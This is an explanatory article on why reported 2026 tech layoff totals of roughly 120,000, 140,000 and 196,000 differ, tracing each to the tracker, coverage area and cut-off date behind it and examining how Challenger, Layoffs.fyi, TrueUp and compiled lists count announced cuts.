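# Why counts of 2026 tech layoffs differ: 120,000, 140,000 and 196,000

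## The three totals and where each came from

News reports variously put the number of tech jobs cut in 2026 at just over 120,000, about 140,000 and about 196,000. All three totals come from real counts, but the counts cover different places and end on different dates. The 140,000 figure is a US count through the end of June. "Over 120,000" fits both the same US count a month earlier and a worldwide count from August. The 196,000 figure dates from late October.

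The numbers come from trackers, which are firms or websites that keep a running total of layoffs from company announcements, news reports or public filings. Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, meaning employers pay it to help dismissed staff find new work. It publishes a monthly report on job cuts across US industries. Layoffs.fyi is a website that Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, started during the pandemic. TrueUp is a job search platform with its own layoff tracker.

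They mostly record announced job cuts, which are reductions that an employer says it plans to make. A cut enters the count when it is announced, whether people leave that day or months later. A year-to-date total adds up all the cuts from 1 January to a stated day, and it means little without that closing day, which headlines usually leave out.

### The Financial Times and its 140,000

The 140,000 figure comes from the Financial Times. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars*, the newspaper reported on Sunday 26 July that American tech companies had cut close to 140,000 jobs since the start of the year, based on its own analysis of corporate filings and Challenger's data. Sarmento (2026) reported the same figure in *Tecnológicas norte-americanas cortaram 140 mil empregos apesar do investimento em IA* on the morning of 25 July, so the analysis was probably online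 a day before the date PYMNTS gives.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), released on 1 July, had already put technology cuts through June at 139,156, up 83 percent on the first half of 2025. HR Dive (2026), a news site for personnel managers, reported that number the same week. Since it rounds to 140,000, the FT's reporters probably took their total from Challenger largely unchanged and used the filings for details about single companies. If so, their count stopped on 30 June, almost four weeks before the story ran.

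The description of Challenger's figure changed slightly as others repeated it. Challenger counts cuts that "U.S.-based employers" have announced. PYMNTS wrote that American companies "have cut" the jobs, and *AI Investment Is Reshaping Where Companies Hire* (Morris, 2026) refers to nearly 140,000 technology jobs eliminated "in the U.S." But announced cuts may not have happened yet, and a U.S.-based employer can cut jobs in India or Ireland.

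The FT's statement that tech accounted for more than a third of all layoffs announced in the US this year does not match Challenger's data. Challenger wrote "nearly a third", and 139,156 out of 443,604 is 31.4 percent. Adding financial technology (7,122 cuts) and telecommunications (2,269), which Challenger lists as separate industries, would bring the tech total to 148,547, or 33.5 percent. But then the FT would have had to write "nearly 150,000". The FT could also have mixed up two monthly reports, since June's tech total divided by May's total for all industries gives 35 percent. It is unclear which of these happened, if either.

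The FT also reported that nearly 50,000 of the cuts came from Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, about 6 percent of their total corporate workforce. Published figures for the four companies add up to almost exactly that:

- Amazon announced about 16,000 cuts on 28 January, according to Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*.
- Oracle finished its fiscal year with about 21,000 fewer employees, as Morris reports.
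- Meta cut roughly 8,000 jobs, a number that appears in Tom's Hardware's *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (2026).
- Microsoft eliminated roughly 4,800 positions in its latest restructuring, again according to Morris.

The sum is 49,800. The FT may have reached its figure another way, but if it added these four numbers, it combined two different measures. Amazon's 16,000 is the number of jobs the company said it would cut. Oracle's 21,000 is the net fall in its headcount from the start of a year to the end. That figure alone doesn't show how many people Oracle laid off, because new hires reduce a net fall and people who resign or retire without being replaced add to it. For example, a company that lays off 10,000 people and hires 4,000 reports a fall of 6,000 if nothing else changes, while one that lays off nobody can still shrink by thousands if it stops replacing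 people who leave.

The period also differs. Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May, so seven of its twelve months fell in 2025. But AlgeriaTech (2026), a technology news site, describes the 21,000 as Oracle's "job cuts this year" and ranks them as the largest single reduction of 2026.

### Two counts just above 120,000

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas published its *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) on 4 June. The report put technology job cuts so far in 2026 at 123,653, including 38,242 in May. Tom's Hardware reported the total the same day and correctly said it covered US tech companies. Quartz (2026) also used the total.

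Tech companies announced another 15,503 cuts in June, raising the total from 123,653 to 139,156. The "over 120,000" reported in early June and the "about 140,000" reported in late July are therefore the same firm's totals through May and through June.

Layoffs.fyi reached the same range two months later by a different method. It lists layoff events, each usually consisting of one company, one date and the number of people laid off, so a company that cuts staff in January and again in May counts as two events. The site covers tech companies worldwide and lists more than 4,400 events at more than 2,900 companies since March 2020, so many companies appear more than once.

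AlgeriaTech gave the site's 2026 total as 125,759 people at 264 companies as of 6 August. It divided the people by the companies and presented the result, 476, as the average size of a layoff event. That figure is the average per company, and the average event is smaller if any company has cut jobs more than once.

Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), from early September, gave Layoffs.fyi's total as 123,305 people at 289 companies. That is 25 more companies than in the August figure but 2,454 fewer people, which is odd for a running total. Lee may have revised a single large entry downward in between, or one of the two outlets may have copied a number wrongly.

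Free Press Journal called the worldwide number global, and AlgeriaTech wrote of a global trend with the cuts concentrated in firms headquartered in the US. Neither presented it as a US number. Without labels, though, Challenger's US total through May and Layoffs.fyi's worldwide total in early September could easily be mistaken for the same count, because they differ by only 348 people.

The near-match is a coincidence, and it is slightly surprising because a worldwide count that covers three extra months should be larger than a count of US employers. Part of the reason the totals are so close is probably that Lee leaves out rumors and unverified reports, and Layoffs.fyi describes its own figures as a likely undercount.

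### TrueUp's 196,000

The largest of the three totals appeared on the technology news site TechRepublic. In *Tech Layoffs 2026*, Gonzales (2026) reported that, by TrueUp's count, layoffs at technology companies had affected 196,349 people as of 23 October. Gonzales cautioned that the figure includes announced reductions, so it does not measure completed layoffs. Gonzales also warned that it counts people in non-technical jobs, such as recruiters and accountants at software companies.

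The 196,000 figure dates from October, though it is often compared with summer figures. TrueUp's total was well below that in the summer. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) put it at just over 135,700 in mid-May, and AlgeriaTech put it at 174,721 people in 520 layoff events in August. AlgeriaTech's article doesn't give an exact date for its figure, but it gives an average of 787 people a day, which implies a count of 222 days, ending on 10 August. On that date, two weeks after the FT's story, TrueUp's total was still more than 21,000 below the one TechRepublic would report in the autumn.

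The different dates explain only part of the difference between the totals. In that same week of August, TrueUp's count was about 175,000 and Layoffs.fyi's was about 126,000.

TrueUp's count appears to be worldwide, though the evidence is indirect. Dayanand (2026), in *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring*, cited TradingPlatforms for at least 153,965 job cuts across the global tech sector as of 2 July, against 246,000 in all of 2025. TradingPlatforms is a website that compiles its totals mainly from other trackers, news reports and public filings. CFO Brew gives approximately 246,000 as TrueUp's total for 2025. The match suggests that TradingPlatforms took its 2025 figure from TrueUp and understood it to be global.

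TradingPlatforms' list is also the better comparison with the FT's 140,000 for readers who want a worldwide figure from the same season. Its total had grown to 163,427 by 8 August, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026; a lakh is 100,000).

Whether 2026 was worse than 2025 also depends on the tracker. Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count had passed its full-year 2025 total of 122,606 people by 6 August. In July the FT found that nearly as many tech workers had lost their jobs so far in 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Digi.no's *Store jobbkutt i amerikanske tekselskaper til tross for KI-boom* (2026). TrueUp's 2026 count was still about 50,000 people below its 2025 total in late October.

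TrueUp's average for 2026 also fell, from 787 people a day in August to about 663 by 23 October, slightly below the 2025 rate of 674. It had added fewer than 22,000 people in the roughly ten weeks between. In August, AlgeriaTech had compared the 787 with the 2025 rate and taken the difference as proof that layoffs were speeding up.

| Figure in the news | Count behind it | Counted up to | Coverage |
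|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 120,000" | Challenger, Gray & Christmas: 123,653 | 31 May 2026 | Cuts announced by US-based tech employers |
| "Over 120,000" | Layoffs.fyi, via AlgeriaTech: 125,759 | 6 August 2026 | Tech companies worldwide |
| "About 140,000" | Financial Times, apparently from the 139,156 of Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 30 June 2026 (story dated 26 July) | Cuts announced by US-based tech employers |
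| "196,000" | TrueUp, via Gonzales: 196,349 | 23 October 2026 | Tech companies, apparently worldwide |

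## How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts

James Challenger started the Chicago outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in 1962. According to Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy*, the staff tracked layoff announcements for years because the firm's work depended on them. The press discovered the list in January 1993, when Sears had just announced 50,000 cuts and IBM was about to announce the first layoffs in its history. Reporters couldn't find figures elsewhere, so they called Challenger.

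The monthly report is a collection of job-cut announcements, not a survey of employers.

### One announcement, step by step

In January 2026 the parcel company UPS said it would cut up to 30,000 jobs after severing ties with Amazon. The cut is easy to follow through that month's Challenger report because it is large enough to stand out in every table.

Challenger can count only the announcements its staff find. Its reports don't list their sources, and outside descriptions differ. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that includes the figures in its economic calendar, says they are based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. According to *difficulties w job cut data* (2014), a post on the statistics blog Statistical Ideas, the firm gathers news about companies and arranges it in tables.

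The second description fits the firm's own account better, though Challenger may well use state filings too. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) explains how the firm handled 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, which are far too few for a mass layoff in the legal sense. The firm cited a press release from the nurses' union, an article on the local news site Gothamist and the website of a software supplier.

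The employer must also be "U.S.-based", a phrase the reports use every month without defining. A company headquartered in the US clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether the American branch of a German or Japanese company does.

Challenger enters the whole cut in the month of the announcement, even if the employer plans to spread it over years. According to a footnote in the July report, some employers announce a range or a multi-year plan, and the firm "records the announced figure". The footnote doesn't specify which end of a range that means. Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* (2026) quotes UPS as saying "as many as 30,000", and Challenger recorded the upper limit of 30,000.

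Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns each entry an industry, a state and a reason. Its *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for January lists 31,243 cuts under Transportation, 31,415 under Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, and 30,784 under Contract Loss. UPS accounts for nearly all the cuts in each of these three categories.

No cut gets two labels of the same kind. In the July report the industries, the states and the reasons each add up to 477,033, the total for the year so far. The 30 industries are:

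- **Making and building things:** Aerospace/Defense, Apparel, Automotive, Chemical, Construction, Consumer Products, Electronics, Food, Industrial Goods, Pharmaceutical
- **Resources and infrastructure:** Energy, Mining, Telecommunications, Transportation, Utility, Warehousing
- **Money and property:** Financial, FinTech, Insurance, Real Estate
- **Other services and the public sector:** Education, Entertainment/Leisure, Government, Health Care/Products, Legal, Media, Non-Profit, Retail, Services
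- **Technology**

(The grouping is only for ease of reading. Challenger lists them alphabetically.)

Challenger seems to classify job cuts by the employer's industry, not by the type of job. It counted Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January, all corporate positions, under Technology, although Amazon also runs one of the world's largest retail and warehouse businesses. Challenger's reports explain a few of the 30 industry headings. Services, for example, includes cleaning, staffing and outsourcing firms that support other businesses. The reports don't explain Technology, so an outsider can't easily predict how Challenger will classify a company like Amazon.

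The state label is less precise. Challenger uses the location of the layoff or of the corporate headquarters, whichever the announcement gives. UPS is based in Georgia but delivers parcels all over the country, so few of the 30,000 jobs can have been in that state. The state table therefore mixes the locations of job cuts with the locations of head offices.

Challenger mostly relies on the employer's stated reason for a job cut. Through July, it used 25 reasons, including store closings, bankruptcy, tariffs, bird flu and artificial intelligence. If an employer gives several, someone at Challenger has to pick one.

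### Jobs outside the United States

When an American company announces a worldwide cut, Challenger appears to count all of it, not only the American part. This is an inference from the numbers, because the reports for January, May and July give no rule for such cuts.

Challenger appears to have counted Dow's job cuts worldwide, not just those in the United States. Dow, a chemical company with plants on several continents, said in January that it would eliminate about 4,500 positions. Challenger's total for the entire chemical industry that month was 4,701, which leaves about 200 for all other chemical companies combined. That is plausible, since the whole industry announced only 101 cuts in April and 100 in May. If Challenger had counted only Dow's American cuts, the other companies would have had to announce an unusually large number to reach the January total.

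The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble provides better evidence. On 19 November it told investors that it would shrink its product-supply workforce (manufacturing and logistics) by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) puts the affected units' staff at 52,000 in 35 countries. If so, the plan would cut 10,400 to 15,600 jobs worldwide.

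The firm's release for that month lists 15,790 job cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The Ohio figure is only 190 above the top of the worldwide range. The release lists 16,807 cuts for Consumer Products as a whole.

Challenger probably entered about 15,600 jobs and listed them all under Ohio. The middle of the range, 13,000, would also fit if other Ohio employers cut more jobs than usual. A count of American jobs alone hardly fits, because even a 30 percent cut would include 13,000 American jobs only if more than 43,000 of the 52,000 people worked in the US.

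The state table has no row for foreign countries, yet it adds up to the full total, so any overseas job that Challenger counts must appear under an American state. The tech figures, which many news outlets call "US job cuts", therefore probably cover cuts by US-based companies wherever the jobs are. The reports don't list the companies behind the totals, so readers can't tell from them how many of the jobs are abroad.

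### The tech total, month by month

Challenger's tech total for 2026 is the sum of its monthly figures. It was 52,050 after the first quarter, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), and 178,450 at the end of November. The published monthly figures agree exactly with the totals. February's figure below is the first-quarter total minus January and March, and the combined figure for September and October is what remains after subtracting the other months.

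| Month of 2026 | Tech cuts announced | Total since 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 22,291 |
| February | 11,039 | 33,330 |
| March | 18,720 | 52,050 |
| April | 33,361 | 85,411 |
| May | 38,242 | 123,653 |
| June | 15,503 | 139,156 |
| July | 9,867 | 149,023 |
| August | 6,103 | 155,126 |
| September and October | 16,375 | 171,501 |
| November | 6,949 | 178,450 |

The headline figures of "over 120,000" and "about 140,000" come from the rows for May and June, respectively. The headlines were about seven weeks apart because the Financial Times published in late July, when June's figure was still the newest. Challenger didn't release July's figure until 6 August.

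More than half of the 139,156 cuts came in April and May. The pace then dropped sharply, and CME Group noted that August had the lowest total of any month so far that year. The slowdown also reduced the year-over-year increase in tech cuts, from 83 percent through June to 16 percent through November. From August to November, tech companies announced 29,427 cuts, less than half of the 64,285 in the same months of 2025.

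Tech job cuts in 2026 had passed the 2025 total by the end of August. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) put the 2025 total at 154,445. The 139,156 cuts counted through June 2026 were 90 percent of that, which matches the FT's remark in July that the year's losses had nearly reached the 2025 total.

### What an announced plan leaves open

P&G's plan shows that an employer may have settled few details of a cut when it enters the count. The range spans 5,200 jobs. The company has four years to carry out the plan, which includes contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Some of the people affected may therefore not be P&G employees. The published accounts don't give a number for layoffs separate from retirements and jobs left unfilled when someone quits.

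The number Challenger chooses from a company's range can change whether total cuts appear to rise or fall. Challenger reported that job cuts across all industries rose to 75,321 in November, 6 percent more than in November 2025 and the most for the month since 2022. If Challenger used the top of P&G's range, using the bottom instead would have reduced the total to 70,121. That is slightly below the November 2025 total, so Challenger could not have reported an increase from a year earlier or the highest November since 2022.

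P&G may also appear in the count more than once. CME Group named it as one of two companies behind a jump in consumer products cuts in August. It is unclear whether those cuts overlap with the November plan, or how Challenger would treat later stages of a plan it has already counted in full. For instance, if P&G announces a plant closing in 2028, Challenger could count the jobs again unless it notices that they are already in the 2026 total.

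Some of the job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts are not layoffs in the ordinary sense. Its 2026 total through July included 9,819 under Voluntary Severance/Buyouts, the category for people who accept money to leave. A footnote in the firm's May report also mentions early retirement offers. CME Group points out that a job cut can also be an opening that the company has not filled or had only planned, in which case nobody loses a job.

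Some announced cuts never happen, perhaps because business picks up or a new chief executive drops the plan. Challenger doesn't appear to subtract these cuts later. The monthly totals it released for all industries between January and November 2026 add up to exactly 692,510, the year-to-date total in its November report. If it had lowered an earlier month's total, the two figures would differ.

The firm has corrected at least one mistake. In its December 2025 report, it acknowledged that the November report had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve months of 2024, and so had given the increase as 54 percent instead of 62 percent. The correction didn't change the count of job cuts.

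Challenger marks 1992 with an asterisk, and its figures for that year look like an estimate. The total is exactly 500,000, and the third and fourth quarters are 151,849 and 151,850. Those quarterly figures would result from taking a round number for the year, subtracting the first two quarters and splitting the rest in half.

Challenger's count covers announced cuts. It may miss companies that lay people off quietly, and CME Group lists jobs eliminated in small batches over a longer period as a known gap. Even very large reductions can be hard to find in the figures. For example, Oracle's headcount fell by about 21,000 in the year to May, but Challenger's March total for the whole tech industry was 18,720.

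So the total overcounts people laid off in some ways and undercounts them in others, and the published data don't show which error is larger. Challenger also doesn't subtract planned hiring from the cuts. It reports hiring plans separately, and tech companies had announced plans to hire 17,231 people through July.

### How closely actual layoffs follow

Challenger's monthly totals can swing sharply because a few companies account for a large share of the cuts. Amazon, UPS and Dow made up almost half of all cuts in January, and the total fell by 55 percent in February. Challenger also doesn't adjust for the season, although companies tend to announce more cuts at some times of year. Month-to-month comparisons can therefore be misleading.

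Economists have checked whether the Challenger series is still useful over longer periods. The most recent test is *Layoff Announcements* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser. It adjusts Challenger's quarterly totals for seasonal patterns and compares them with layoffs and discharges in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly US government survey that asks a sample of employers how many people they hired and how many left.

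The author then ran a Granger causality test on data that excluded the pandemic. The test checks whether past announcements and past layoffs together predict layoffs better than past layoffs alone, but it doesn't establish causes, despite its name. Adding announcements did improve the predictions, and a result this strong would turn up less than one time in a hundred if announcements had no predictive value.

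This is decent evidence that announcements help predict what comes next. It doesn't show that 1,000 announced cuts lead to 1,000 layoffs. A series that was always three times too high could pass the same test, as long as it rose and fell at the right times. The test also covers the whole economy, and tech could behave differently.

*Challenger Layoffs Highest Since 2002* (Moeller, 2009) compared announced cuts with changes in the number of people on US payrolls over ten years, using three-month averages for the cuts and three-month changes for payrolls. The correlation was −0.67, so payrolls tended to shrink when announcements rose. Squaring that gives 0.45, so announcements accounted for a little under half of the variation in payrolls. The link may be weaker in calmer times, because the ten years included two recessions, when announcements surge and payrolls collapse together. Payrolls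 also depend on hiring. Moeller cautioned that companies achieve many announced cuts through attrition or early retirement, and that others never occur.

On 5 November 2025, the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) told clients that the relationship between Challenger's announcements and actual layoffs had "loosened lately". Pantheon considered WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to give before a mass layoff or plant closing, a better guide.

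Independent research supports that preference. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, adds up the workers affected in a collection of WARN notices. The totals moved closely with layoffs in JOLTS and rose before new claims for unemployment benefits did. The paper didn't test Challenger's series, so it can't settle which source is better. But a WARN notice usually concerns particular workers at a particular site about two months before they lose their jobs, while an announcement like P&G's may concern a percentage of a workforce in 35 countries four years from now.

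## How Layoffs.fyi, TrueUp and similar lists count

Layoffs.fyi publishes the individual entries behind its total, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas doesn't. Anyone can look up a company and follow a link to the source of its layoff number.

Roger Lee keeps Layoffs.fyi himself and defines "tech company" loosely. According to the site's press page, he enters a layoff if the media has reported it, the company has announced it or he has verified it in some other way. On the front page, *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, he also asks visitors to tell him about missing layoffs, but a tip alone isn't enough for an entry. He expects his total to be too low because he enters only what he can verify.

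The total also leaves out some layoffs at companies on the list, because some companies announce only the percentage of staff they are cutting. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, the site's page for layoffs linked to AI, has separate columns for the number of employees and the percentage of staff. Its entry for the carmaker Lucid Motors lists a 12 percent cut but no number of people, so it adds nothing to the total.

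These gaps may be common. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), a software-generated report based on Lee's company pages, covers 143 entries from January 2025 to July 2026. Of these, 46 have no headcount, and the other 97 add up to 41,605 people, an average of 429. At the same average, the 46 would add almost 20,000 people. They are probably smaller, because reporters usually find out the number when a big company cuts thousands of jobs. The sample also leaves out Oracle's and Amazon's biggest cuts, since its largest entry is Dell's 11,000.

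Lee's total for 2025 is further evidence that some entries have no headcount. In the spring, Helhoski and VanderKnyff reported it as 122,549 people at 257 companies. By August it was 122,606 people at 278 companies, an increase of 21 companies but only 57 people. Either most of the new entries had no headcount, or Lee lowered other entries by about as much as the new ones added.

### The fall in Lee's 2026 total

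Lee's 2026 total rose in jumps during the spring. On 1 April the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported about 40,480 people laid off at more than 70 companies. The Indian news site LatestLY later reported 71,447 at 80 companies. One entry of about 30,000 for Oracle would account for nearly all of the increase. May had nearly 28,900 layoffs, up from 10,577 in May 2025, according to SightsIn Plus' *Tech Layoffs Cross 1 Lakh in 2026 as May Job Cuts Surge* (2026).

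Growth slowed over the summer. TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*, which quotes Reuters, and TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI reducing workforce* (2026) both cover Oracle's annual filing and give counts from late June. Notebookcheck's *Tech layoffs in 2026 have already surpassed last year's total* (2026) covers the first seven months. The blog post *Tech is shedding jobs faster than last year* (2026), from the domain name seller .TECH, and TechTarget's *AI, economic pressures and other causes of Big Tech layoffs* (2026) give counts from August, as does AlgeriaTech.

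| Date in 2026 | People on Layoffs.fyi | Companies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | about 40,480 | more than 70 | RTÉ |
| April | 71,447 | 80 | LatestLY |
| May | 101,550 | 120 | LatestLY |
| 8 June | 116,739 | not given | SightsIn Plus |
| Late June | more than 119,800 | 196 | TechRepublic |
| Late June | 121,462 | 197 | TechSpot |
| End of July | more than 124,000 | not given | Notebookcheck |
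| 6 August | 125,759 | 264 | AlgeriaTech |
| August | 126,488 | 274 | .TECH |
| August | 127,180 | 284 | TechTarget |
| 2 September | 123,305 | 289 | Free Press Journal |

The total rises steadily across the three August readings, by about 700 people for every ten companies added. The September total is 3,875 lower than the last August total, even though the list had gained five companies.

A copying error probably doesn't explain the fall, because the August figures come from three publications and are consistent with each other. Free Press Journal also calculated that its total was 699 above the 2025 total, which is correct for 123,305. Lee must therefore have lowered or removed entries, by at least 3,875 people in total.

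Lee had probably taken people out of entries earlier in the summer as well. Between TechSpot's reading in late June and AlgeriaTech's on 6 August, the list gained 67 companies but only 4,297 people. Microsoft alone cut roughly 4,800 people in July, so unless Lee added those cuts after 6 August, he must have reduced other entries between the two readings.

Oracle's entry definitely shrank. It was about 30,000 in the spring, and Free Press Journal gave it as close to 21,000 in September. That drop of roughly 9,000 is more than twice the fall in the total, but the published figures don't show when Lee made the change. His press page doesn't give a rule for corrections or explain the fall in the total, so the cause of that fall is still unknown.

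Lee's figure for 2025 may have gone down too. TechSpot wrote in June that 121,462 was 3,000 short of the total for all of 2025, which would put that total at about 124,500, almost 2,000 more than in the reports before and after. But TechSpot may have made a mistake.

Keenable's report gives another figure for 2 September, 115,430 people at 152 companies. Those numbers fit the rest of the series only around the start of June, so the software probably used an old copy of the site.

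The revisions also affect forecasts. According to AlgeriaTech, Layoffs.fyi projected about 210,000 layoffs for all of 2026. This looks like a simple extrapolation, because 125,759 people in 218 days comes to 210,560 in a full year. The same calculation with the 2 September count, less than four weeks later, gives about 184,000, which is more than 26,000 lower.

### What TrueUp counts

TrueUp seems to add a cut to its total as soon as the company announces it. CFO Brew reported that TrueUp's April figure included Meta's layoffs, although most of the people affected didn't lose their jobs until May.

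TrueUp's job search site lists past layoffs on each company's page. For example, the page for a startup in Britain or Ireland shows one layoff, in September 2022, with "40 impacted" and a share of 10 percent. This is further evidence that TrueUp counts layoffs outside the United States.

The page doesn't show whether the company announced both numbers. TrueUp could have had only the percentage and multiplied it by the company's headcount. If it does this regularly, it can estimate the size of many layoffs that Lee has to leave blank. The articles that quote TrueUp's total don't explain how it handles such cases, how much evidence it requires or what it does when a company later changes its plans. AlgeriaTech says that TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi use different methods and count somewhat different groups, but doesn't describe the differences.

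TrueUp recorded almost 50,000 layoffs in March, about 18,600 in April and nearly 16,000 in the first half of May. Its total by mid-May was just over 135,700, which leaves roughly 51,000 for January and February. The March figure includes 30,000 for Oracle, the same number Lee seems to have used at first.

Some writers mix TrueUp's numbers with those of Layoffs.fyi. An August post by .TECH gave Layoffs.fyi's total of 126,488 and, in the next sentence, a pace of roughly 763 people a day in 2026, against 674 in 2025. At 763 a day, the total would have reached 126,488 after 166 days, in mid-June. The 674 is TrueUp's rate for 2025, so the 763 is probably TrueUp's as well.

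### Why TrueUp's 2025 total is twice as large

The two trackers' totals for 2025 differ far more than their counts for any single layoff. Lee counted 122,606 people laid off. TrueUp's exact total appears to be 245,953, which the recruiting company Index.dev (2026) reports along with 783 layoff events.

TrueUp's total is probably higher than Lee's mainly because its list is longer. Its events weren't unusually large, averaging 314 people, while Lee's total works out to 441 people per company. To match TrueUp's 783 events, Lee would need almost three layoffs at each of his 278 companies. Keenable's sample averaged only 1.2 entries per company, and at that rate Lee would have had about 330 events in 2025, fewer than half of TrueUp's.

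Missing headcounts probably can't explain all of the difference between Lee's 2025 total and TrueUp's. If a third of Lee's entries had no number, as in Keenable's sample, and those layoffs were as large on average as the others, including them would raise his total to about 181,000, still some 65,000 below TrueUp's.

Lee's total is probably too low. Challenger counted 154,445 tech cuts in 2025 at US-based employers alone. The company database Crunchbase counted about 127,000 at US-based tech companies, according to TechTarget. Lee's total is below both, but a complete worldwide list should be well above them unless it defines tech much more narrowly.

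Lee's coverage may also have become thinner. According to Helhoski and VanderKnyff, Layoffs.fyi counted 152,922 people laid off at 551 companies for 2024. For 2025 it counted about half as many companies and a fifth fewer people, while Crunchbase's US count rose by a third, from 95,667. Perhaps fewer companies laid people off in 2025 but the largest cuts were bigger. Or Lee, who works through the news by himself, may have recorded fewer of the small layoffs.

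None of this shows that TrueUp's total is right. A list can be longer because it covers more layoffs, includes companies that others wouldn't call tech, or contains the same layoff twice. To find out which reasons apply, someone would have to compare the two lists entry by entry. Lee offers journalists a full export of his Layoffs.fyi data on request.

### Skillsyncer

Skillsyncer keeps a smaller list. It draws on company announcements, filings with the US securities regulator, news outlets such as Bloomberg and Reuters, and LinkedIn, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026). Skillsyncer recorded 155 layoffs affecting 100,443 people in the first four months of 2026. Like Lee's sum, the total leaves out layoffs for which the company gave only a percentage.

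Skillsyncer's figure for March comes to about 49,800, very close to TrueUp's, partly because one company, Oracle, made up about 60 percent of the month on both lists. But through the end of April, TrueUp's total was about 119,700 people, roughly 19,000 more than Skillsyncer's.

### Lists made from other lists

TradingPlatforms and RationalFX take most of their data from other sources, though their totals look like those of independent trackers. HR Dive describes TradingPlatforms as a British "broker connection firm", and LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) describes RationalFX as a foreign exchange comparison site.

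TradingPlatforms' sources were several databases of WARN notices, TrueUp, the news site TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi, according to HR Dive. IT Edge News' *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026) lists the same four kinds of source for RationalFX. A 2025 list also used them and counted 184,000 layoffs worldwide through 21 October, according to IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025).

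RationalFX's total for 2026 was 30,700 layoffs in February, according to TechNode Global (2026), and 78,557 in the spring. TradingPlatforms' total was 80,117 in April, according to Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026).

The two spring totals are within 2 percent of each other. RationalFX attributed 59,510 of the layoffs to 54 US companies, and TradingPlatforms attributed 61,650 to 62. This agreement doesn't confirm the totals, because two people who add up the same web pages should get similar results whether the pages are right or wrong. For instance, if TrueUp enters a layoff at twice its real size, the error can end up in both lists, and comparing the three won't reveal it.

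The RationalFX and TradingPlatforms lists are closely related, since both put Oracle's cuts at exactly 25,254 when other trackers rounded them to the nearest thousand. Both also compare their totals with TrueUp's figure for 2025. This makes 2026 look milder than it should, because TradingPlatforms' own count was about 11,000 below TrueUp's in early August.

A list that takes data from Layoffs.fyi can still differ from it by thousands of people at a single company, because its compilers make their own choices. Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026) gives the four largest entries on TradingPlatforms' list as Oracle, Amazon, the IT services company Cognizant with 15,000 and Meta with 10,400. Layoffs.fyi lists 11,000 for Dell, which would have put it ahead of Meta, so TradingPlatforms must have left Dell out or given it a smaller number. Free Press Journal's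 ranking of the largest entries on Layoffs.fyi doesn't include Cognizant.

Layoffs.fyi, TrueUp and Skillsyncer aren't fully independent, because they all depend on the press. In the spring, all three listed about 30,000 layoffs at Oracle. An independent check requires a source that collects its information differently, such as WARN notices or a government survey of employers.

### How the same layoff can enter twice

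Combining WARN notices with news reports can easily count the same layoffs twice, because a notice usually covers one site, while a news report often gives one number for the whole company.

Two lists can record the same layoff under different company names and months. LayoffCheck's *Oracle Layoffs* lists Oracle's layoff of 158 people in Pleasanton, California, under "Oracle" on 1 April, the date of the notice. Layoff Tracker, another small site, lists it under "Oracle America Inc" on 1 June, the date it took effect. A simple search for duplicates would miss the match. The 158 people are presumably also part of the worldwide number in the press, so someone who merged all three sources could count them three times.

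Duplicates of this kind are small. Oracle's notices for 2026 on Layoff Tracker add up to 1,289 people, less than 1 percent of TradingPlatforms' total in July. Counting a company's announcement twice would matter more. Meta's cut of roughly 8,000 was in the news in April, when the company announced it, and again in May, when it took place. A compiler who mistook the May reports for a new layoff would count the same people twice.

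Some lists may have added reports together in this way for Oracle. TradingPlatforms and RationalFX listed 25,254 layoffs at the company, and Skillsyncer listed 30,254. The matching last three digits suggest that someone added 254 people from a smaller report to a round 25,000 or 30,000. It is unclear whether the round number already included them.

There is no sign that duplicates have inflated the compiled totals overall. TradingPlatforms' total was still below TrueUp's in August, so the layoffs it left out or entered at a smaller size outweighed any it counted twice.

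### Why brokers publish layoff totals

Brokerage and currency sites have no obvious need for layoff data, so they probably publish it for publicity. Layoffs are in the news almost every week, reporters want a current total, and articles that use one usually name the firm that supplied it. Readers of HR Dive, LeadDev and TechNode Global would otherwise seldom come across a foreign exchange comparison site.

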